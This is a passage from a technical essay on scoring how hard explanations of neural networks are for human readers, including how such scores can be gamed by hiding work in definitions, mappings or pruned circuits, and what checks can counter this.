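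After making their predictions, people described the rule in words, and earned more if someone else could use the description to predict outputs. They described the rule correctly only 65% as often as they predicted successfully. Researchers who ask readers to write down what they have learned, as was done to set the learning bound in the Island Game, will therefore tend to underestimate what readers know.

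When several rules fitted the examples, people who settled on one chose the simplest, as measured by partition or sparsity complexity, more than two thirds of the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked it less than a third of the time. Someone teaching an unfamiliar feature through examples should therefore expect readers to adopt the simplest idea that fits, and include examples that rule it out if it is wrong.

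### Scores calculated without readers

Recruiting readers for every explanation would be slow, so several teams have tried to calculate difficulty directly. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, propose a "cognitive complexity score" for algorithms. They draw the algorithm as a graph of operations that the intended reader already knows. For each operation n, they count the operations that feed into it, P(n), and the conditions the reader must keep in mind, C(n), and add 1 for the operation itself. The score is

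$$CC = \sum_n e^{\,C(n)+P(n)+1}$$

The exponential reflects the idea that each additional element makes an operation much harder to understand. Suppose a program calculates total revenue from prices and quantities. A reader who knows only multiplication and addition has two operations to understand, for a score of e + e² ≈ 10.1. A reader who knows the dot product, which does both at once, has only one, for a score of e ≈ 2.7. If the program counts only items priced above $10, the condition raises the scores to 27.5 and 7.4.

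Lalor and Guo also scored two methods of recommending films. One, which adjusts an average rating for the film and the viewer, scored 172 for all readers. The other, which looks for viewers with similar tastes, scored 360 for readers with school mathematics and 259 for readers who know vectors. They say their scoring method also covers deep neural networks, but they don't score one.

The score handles the reader's library well, but it leaves out most of the step count. Repeating an operation over a whole list adds nothing to the score, so the cosine formula would score the same with 113 candidates as with 113,000. The score therefore measures how hard a procedure is to understand but not the work of using it.

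The choice of e is also arbitrary. Lalor and Guo more or less accept this when they say that other functions could replace the exponential. One operation with five elements scores 148, more than the 111 for 15 operations with two elements each. With 2 in place of e, the scores are 32 and 60, so the order reverses. Lalor and Guo tested no readers, although they could have used reading times to find out which base fits better. The COGAM team did estimate its constants from reading times, though one of the published values is doubtful.

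Such scores often fail when applied to software. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 metrics of code, documentation and developer experience with how well developers understood pieces of code. None of the metrics captured understanding, though combining several helped somewhat. Another team reanalysed the data and found a small but significant relationship between features of the code and understanding.

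A metric called Cognitive Complexity, unrelated to the score above despite its name, has done better. It adds one point for each loop, condition or other break in the flow of a program, and more if these are nested. Three loops in a row score 3, while three loops inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, tested it on data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. It correlated with the time people took and with how understandable they rated the code. The results for correct answers and physiological signals were mixed. As in the experiment with prices, a score that predicts one kind of measurement may be of little use for predicting another.

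Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe two studies that suggest the source of the difficulty. In the first, Kasto and a colleague compared code metrics with students' marks in a programming exam. Some metrics predicted how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but none predicted how well they explained its purpose in plain English. Those metrics seem to reflect how hard a program is to trace more than how hard its purpose is to understand.

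The other study, by Peitek and colleagues, used a brain scanner and took the deactivation of certain regions as a sign of concentration. The number of lines was the metric most weakly related to concentration. DepDegree, which counts how many earlier values the operations in a program depend on, was more strongly related, as one would expect if links between values take more effort than length does. But the sample was small, the researchers hadn't chosen the programs for this purpose, and another standard metric, which counts the possible paths through a program, was associated with lower concentration.

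### Language models as stand-in readers

A language model is an attractive substitute for human readers because it could read thousands of explanations in a day. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested one called Centaur. It is a version of Llama 3.1, a general language model, trained further on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. They gave Centaur and the original Llama 3.1 the tasks from nine studies of how people understand programs, and compared the models' predictions with people's answers.

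Centaur's predictions were closer to the human answers than Llama's. They also depended less on seeing a participant's earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task. That makes it less likely that Centaur was merely picking up habits such as a preference for "yes".

This is encouraging, but a model can be closer than Llama and still not close enough to replace people. Nearly half of the 25,554 human responses were readability ratings from a single study. The models also predicted people's answers and ratings, but not how long people took or what they would pay to stop. An effort measure needs that data too, and a model that matches people's mistakes might still predict it poorly. There is also reason for caution in the experiment on electrical circuits, where the language models acting as judges didn't prefer the explanations that helped some people most.

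Training better stand-ins will require more data on people, and much of the existing data is hard to get. Lehmen and colleagues began by reviewing 95 articles, 62 of which had no link to their data.

### An experiment with explanations of networks

The people in these experiments followed letter rules, played a simple game or read code. None of them read an explanation of a network's internal parts, so the results can't supply weights for that kind of explanation, though they do suggest how an experiment could measure them.

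Researchers would need several equally faithful explanations of the same network that differ in one demand on the reader at a time. Networks that do modular addition are suitable if the modulus is small enough for people to finish the calculation.

| Cost | What to change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | The number of candidates the reader must check | The formula and the peak load |
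| Peak load | Whether the reader finishes one branch of a sum before starting another | The text and the number of steps |
| Chunks | Whether readers have practised with the labels beforehand | The whole explanation |
| Library | Whether a concept has a familiar name or an invented one with a definition | The steps |

Each reader should see several explanations, because readers differ widely. Suppose the difference between two explanations is $0.24, the value of one state, and the standard deviation across readers is $0.91. If each person saw only one explanation, researchers would need about 230 people per explanation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing each person's responses to both explanations removes much of that variation.

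The researchers should record time, mistakes and the price of avoiding another round, and analyse them separately. They should also score each prediction twice, once against what the explanation implies and once against what the network does. A reader who correctly applies a misleading label such as "legal language" will still mispredict the network on some inputs. Those mistakes come from an unfaithful explanation and shouldn't count as reading errors.

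A simple model for the time that reader i takes with explanation j would be

$$T_{ij} = r_i\,\bigl(w_N N_j + w_S S_j + w_D D_{ij} + g(P_j)\bigr) + \text{error}$$

r is the reader's own pace, N the number of chunks, S the number of steps, D the length of the definitions this reader lacks, and P the peak load. The weights w and the curve g are fitted to the data. Peak load gets a curve instead of a weight because each further item in memory may not add the same amount of time. The fitted curve would show how many extra steps take as long as one more item in memory, a figure missing from the earlier experiments.

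The model should predict results for new readers and new networks, and do so better than a much simpler model that uses only the length of the text. If length predicts the new times equally well, there is little reason to count anything else when estimating how long readers will take.

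## Whether the measure can be gamed

An effort measure that predicts reading times well can stop doing so once people use it to pick explanations with low scores. Gaming the measure means lowering an explanation's score without making it easier to understand at the same level of faithfulness, and it can happen unintentionally. Suppose a search program produces 1,000 explanations of a network, each of which would take a reader 100 minutes, and the measure's errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The explanation with the lowest score will appear to take about 68 minutes because it has the largest error in its favour.

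Gaming matters much more when the measure is a target for search or training than when it is only used to report on finished explanations. If someone writes one explanation and scores it afterwards, the measure's error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Training is the worst case, because it changes the explanation in whatever direction lowers the score, including directions the designers never considered. Many interpretability tools already use a penalty for complexity as a training target.

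### Definitions and dictionaries

The simplest way to lower a score is to move the difficult material into a definition. "Apply the Q-rule to a and b" is a one-step explanation of the network that adds modulo 113. If the Q-rule is the full table of answers, printed in an appendix, the reader still needs all 87,000 bits, but a scorer who reads only the main text will not count them.

Sparse autoencoders can do this on a much larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of features from a learned dictionary, with a penalty on how many features are active at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that this penalty alone favours ever larger dictionaries. At the extreme, the dictionary has an entry for every activation pattern in the data, so each input needs only one.

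They propose counting bits instead. If L features are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the description takes at most about

$$L\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, that makes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 5,376 for writing out the 768 activations directly. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits. Their own formula gives only 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The typical autoencoder still wins, but by much less.

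It would lose to a smaller lookup table. A dictionary only needs entries for activations that occur in the data, and with a billion tokens, pointing to one entry takes 30 bits. The formula then gives 37 bits per token, which is so low because it leaves out the length of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their full definition but treat its length as negligible for large datasets, which is reasonable only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. At 7 bits per number, each entry takes 5,376 bits. Over a billion tokens, a billion entries add 5,376 bits per token, while 25,000 entries add 0.13.

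A person can't spread the effort of learning a dictionary over a billion tokens. Someone who reads explanations of ten tokens could meet 650 different features and would need a label for each. An effort measure should therefore include the effort of learning the definitions a reader will meet, divided by the number of times that reader will use them.

The same team shows that counting active features can also favour pointless extra entries. Suppose two features each occur independently on 10% of inputs. Adding a third entry for "both at once" lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the average description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. The team also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones had features that looked like whole digits copied from the data, while the one with the shortest description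 had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. The choice of target therefore affects what a search finds, although the team judged the features by eye and did not test readers.

### Many trivial steps

An author can also game any measure that depends mainly on the hardest step by splitting that step into many easy ones. In Lalor and Guo's score, an operation that uses the results of twelve others scores e¹³, or about 442,000. Splitting it into eleven operations with two inputs each reduces the total to 221.

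Splitting a calculation into small steps is sometimes a real improvement, as when a reader adds twelve numbers one at a time. But any network can be split up in this way. The language model that Bushnaq's team studied has about 28 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. Its complete calculation is a perfectly faithful explanation, and with paper for the intermediate results, almost no step involves more than four numbers. At the 2.2 seconds per multiplication that Bettman's team measured, a person would need nearly two years without a break to predict one token. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of running time, so all those multiplications would add only about 25 bits.

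Gauderis and colleagues warn that a reader can't combine the pieces of an exponentially large diagram. They cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a polynomial number of pieces, each of which depends on only a few variables, so diagrams need not grow that fast. But if small pieces always exist, an effort measure that limits only the size of each piece rules out almost nothing, so the scorer must also limit the number of steps.

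### Work hidden in the mapping

An explanation of a network's internal steps needs a mapping from the network's activations to the variables in the explanation. This mapping is often separate software that readers never see, so it is easy to hide work there.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about computation in general. They argued that if almost any mapping is allowed, it becomes trivial to say that a physical system carries out a particular computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted mappings, but they leave open which class is right.

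*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping between algorithm and network is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs never produce identical activations. The paper also tests this on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". The proposed explanation has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the answer is the other person.

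The standard test of such an explanation is to run the model on two sentences, copy the variable's value from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. To copy the value, the experimenter uses a mapping to convert the activations into new numbers, swaps some of these, and converts them back with the inverse mapping. When the mapping was a neural network with eight layers, the explanation passed 100% of these tests, even on untrained models with random weights. Those models couldn't do the task, so the mapping must have been doing it.

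Whether a scorer should count the mapping against an explanation depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who only wants to predict answers can ignore the mapping, but someone who wants to check or edit the network has to use it, and so the simple explanation comes with a second, unexplained network.

### A familiar name for something else

Restricting the mapping to simple, linear functions helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The neuron records the subject's gender but connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear mapping can still combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb, and treat the two as one feature. Swapping that feature between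 a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb from "is" to "are". This result passes the standard test for showing that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, even though it doesn't.

They found a false feature of this kind in a real language model, and another in Llama 3.1 that could easily mislead people. Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible explanation is that it carries the one, as children learn to at school. They used a linear mapping to find a "carry-one" feature, and swapping it changed the tens digit as this explanation predicts. But removing the two dimensions identified by the mapping lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

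The small drop doesn't rule out a minor role for the feature, and networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the team could also link the same carrying signal to adding amounts other than ten, which makes no sense if the model uses the signal to carry.

"Carry the one" is an ideal label by an effort measure because nearly every reader already knows the concept, so it needs no definition and takes up only one place in memory. Unlike the "legal language" label, which was misleading because the feature responded to the wrong inputs, "carry the one" identifies the right inputs. The error is in claiming that the model uses the concept.

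### Six components or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues give the clearest example of a small explanation that scores well by leaving things out. Given "The princess lost", their language model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. To find which simple pieces of the model's weight matrices were responsible, they trained an importance score for each piece, with one penalty for using many pieces and another for failing to predict "her".

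When they judged the prediction with the unimportant pieces switched off, only six pieces remained. These form two short pathways. One carries the information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely after it. A reader can understand this in a minute or two.

But when the team searched for the most damaging way to turn down the other pieces, a test they call adversarial masking, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When they repeated the pruning with this search included, 150 pieces remained.

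| What happens to the pieces outside the graph | Probability of "her", six pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Turned down by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Turned down in the most damaging way found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other pathways that favour different words. Switching off everything else also switches off those pathways. The small graph therefore explains the network well when most of its parts are switched off, but not the full network that people use.

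Six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is suspicious because a faithful explanation should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its preferred answer. But comparing confidence wouldn't have been enough to choose between the graphs, because the larger one is even more confident when everything else is off. Random masking wasn't enough either, since a 14-piece graph that the team pruned with it also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

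The six-piece graph is 25 times smaller, but the two graphs are not equally faithful, so comparing their sizes does little to show which is the better explanation. Even the larger graph is incomplete. In the worst case found, its probability is 0.443, compared with the model's 0.586. The team traced its main pathways but did not try to understand all 150 pieces. They suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that finds small circuits by switching everything else off.

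### Giving away the answer

In a simulation task, an explanation can give away the output without conveying any of the reasoning. This is called leakage. For example, if the explanation is "For 100 and 50, the five waves all peak at 37", a reader who doesn't know what a cosine is can copy the 37, which takes one step and gives perfect accuracy, even though the explanation sounds like an account of the network's method.

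Leakage can be less obvious. If someone labels a part of the language model "favours *her*", a reader can predict the next word from the label without following either pathway.

One way to detect leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer, is to give some readers the explanation without the input. Suppose readers are right 40% of the time with only the input, 85% with only the explanation and 90% with both. Most of the apparent benefit could then come from leakage. The experimenters could report the benefit separately for questions that readers can't answer from the explanation alone, but this requires more readers and may leave few questions.

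A simpler safeguard is to fix the explanation before choosing the inputs. An author who doesn't know which numbers the reader will have to add can't include the answer and has to give a rule. This doesn't work for an explanation of a single prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost". In that case, the experimenters can change the input and ask the reader what the network will predict. A reader who has only learned the answer will still say "her" when "prince" replaces "princess".

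### Plain bit counts

Most of these moves also lower a plain bit count.

| Move | Plain bit count | Effort measure |
|---|---|---|
| Put the hard part in an appendix | Falls if the scorer skips the appendix | Falls if the scorer skips the appendix |
| Give an unfamiliar feature a familiar name | Falls if the name replaces a longer description | Falls further, since the reader needs no definition |
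| Split a hard step into many easy ones | Usually rises | Falls if the hardest step dominates the score |
| Leave out the mapping | Falls | Falls |
| Drop parts that the faithfulness test doesn't check | Falls | Falls |
| Compress the text until it is hard to read | Falls | Rises |

The main reason to use an effort measure is that it blocks the last move. But it has more weights and ceilings to set, and a search can exploit an error in any of them. For example, if the scorer sets the weight for a multiplication too low, the search will favour explanations full of multiplications. A bit count has fewer settings, but someone who can add commands to the language can make almost any explanation short.

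### Charging for definitions and fixing the library

Counting every definition, including dictionary entries and mappings, removes the benefit of hiding material in them. Tracing every term to its definition can take considerable work, and the scorer also has to decide how many uses to spread each definition over. Fixing the library in advance prevents authors from declaring their own terms familiar, but it also penalises an author who has good reason to introduce a new concept, at least until readers have learned it.

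Neither rule would catch "carry the one", because it belongs in any reasonable library. Gauderis and colleagues are stricter, requiring that someone be able to reconstruct what each part does from its description, within a set tolerance. This rules out empty labels such as "a mathematical function". It might not rule out the false carrying feature, which does distinguish sums that carry from sums that don't. To catch that feature, the scorer also has to remove it and check whether the network gets worse at addition.

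### New inputs and adversarial checks

Testing an explanation on new inputs blocks memorised answers only if the inputs differ from the training data in the right way. The eight-layer mapping passed on sentences it hadn't seen in training, and failed only when Sutter and colleagues used names that had never appeared in the training sentences. Ordinary held-out data, drawn from the same list of names, would not have revealed this failure.

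The six-piece graph also passes an even more natural test. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced "princess" with "lady", the same six pieces still predicted "her", again with a probability of 0.895. With the other pieces turned down at random, the probability was only 0.275. A reader using the small graph would therefore have predicted the right word for both sentences, and a simulation task would have counted this as a success.

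Adversarial checks catch the six-piece graph, but they take a lot of compute, and the explanations that pass are much longer. The checks on the "princess" graphs used only four steps of search, and a longer search might do more damage, so two explanations are comparable only if they were tested with the same search.

A very strong search can also reject good explanations by combining tiny effects from many pieces that hardly matter in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the standard on changes people might realistically make when studying or editing the network. This is sensible for everyday work but less reassuring for someone worried about rare failures, who may not know in advance which changes matter. Adversarial checks also test only whether the listed pieces are enough, so they would not reveal that one of them is mislabeled.

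### Fresh readers

New human readers are the best check on the effort score. If an author moves a definition to an appendix, readers who need it will still have to look it up, which will show in how long they take. These readers should not have seen earlier versions, since anyone who has will already know some of the terms. A search that keeps using the same panel will also start to fit that panel's habits.

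Human readers are too expensive to use at every stage. At the earlier estimate of about 230 readers per explanation, testing 1,000 candidates would take about 230,000. Language models are much cheaper substitutes, but a search can exploit their mistakes as easily as a formula's. It makes more sense to search with a cheap score and use human readers only for the last few candidates.

Readers can't judge faithfulness. They would almost certainly find six pieces easier than 150, but they couldn't tell from the small graph what was missing. The final candidates therefore need to be tested with new readers and on the network itself, using tests that the search never used. If the chosen explanation has a score of 68 minutes and new readers take 100, the score is 32 minutes too low because the search exploited errors in the measure, and the scorer should correct the measure before running the search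 again.
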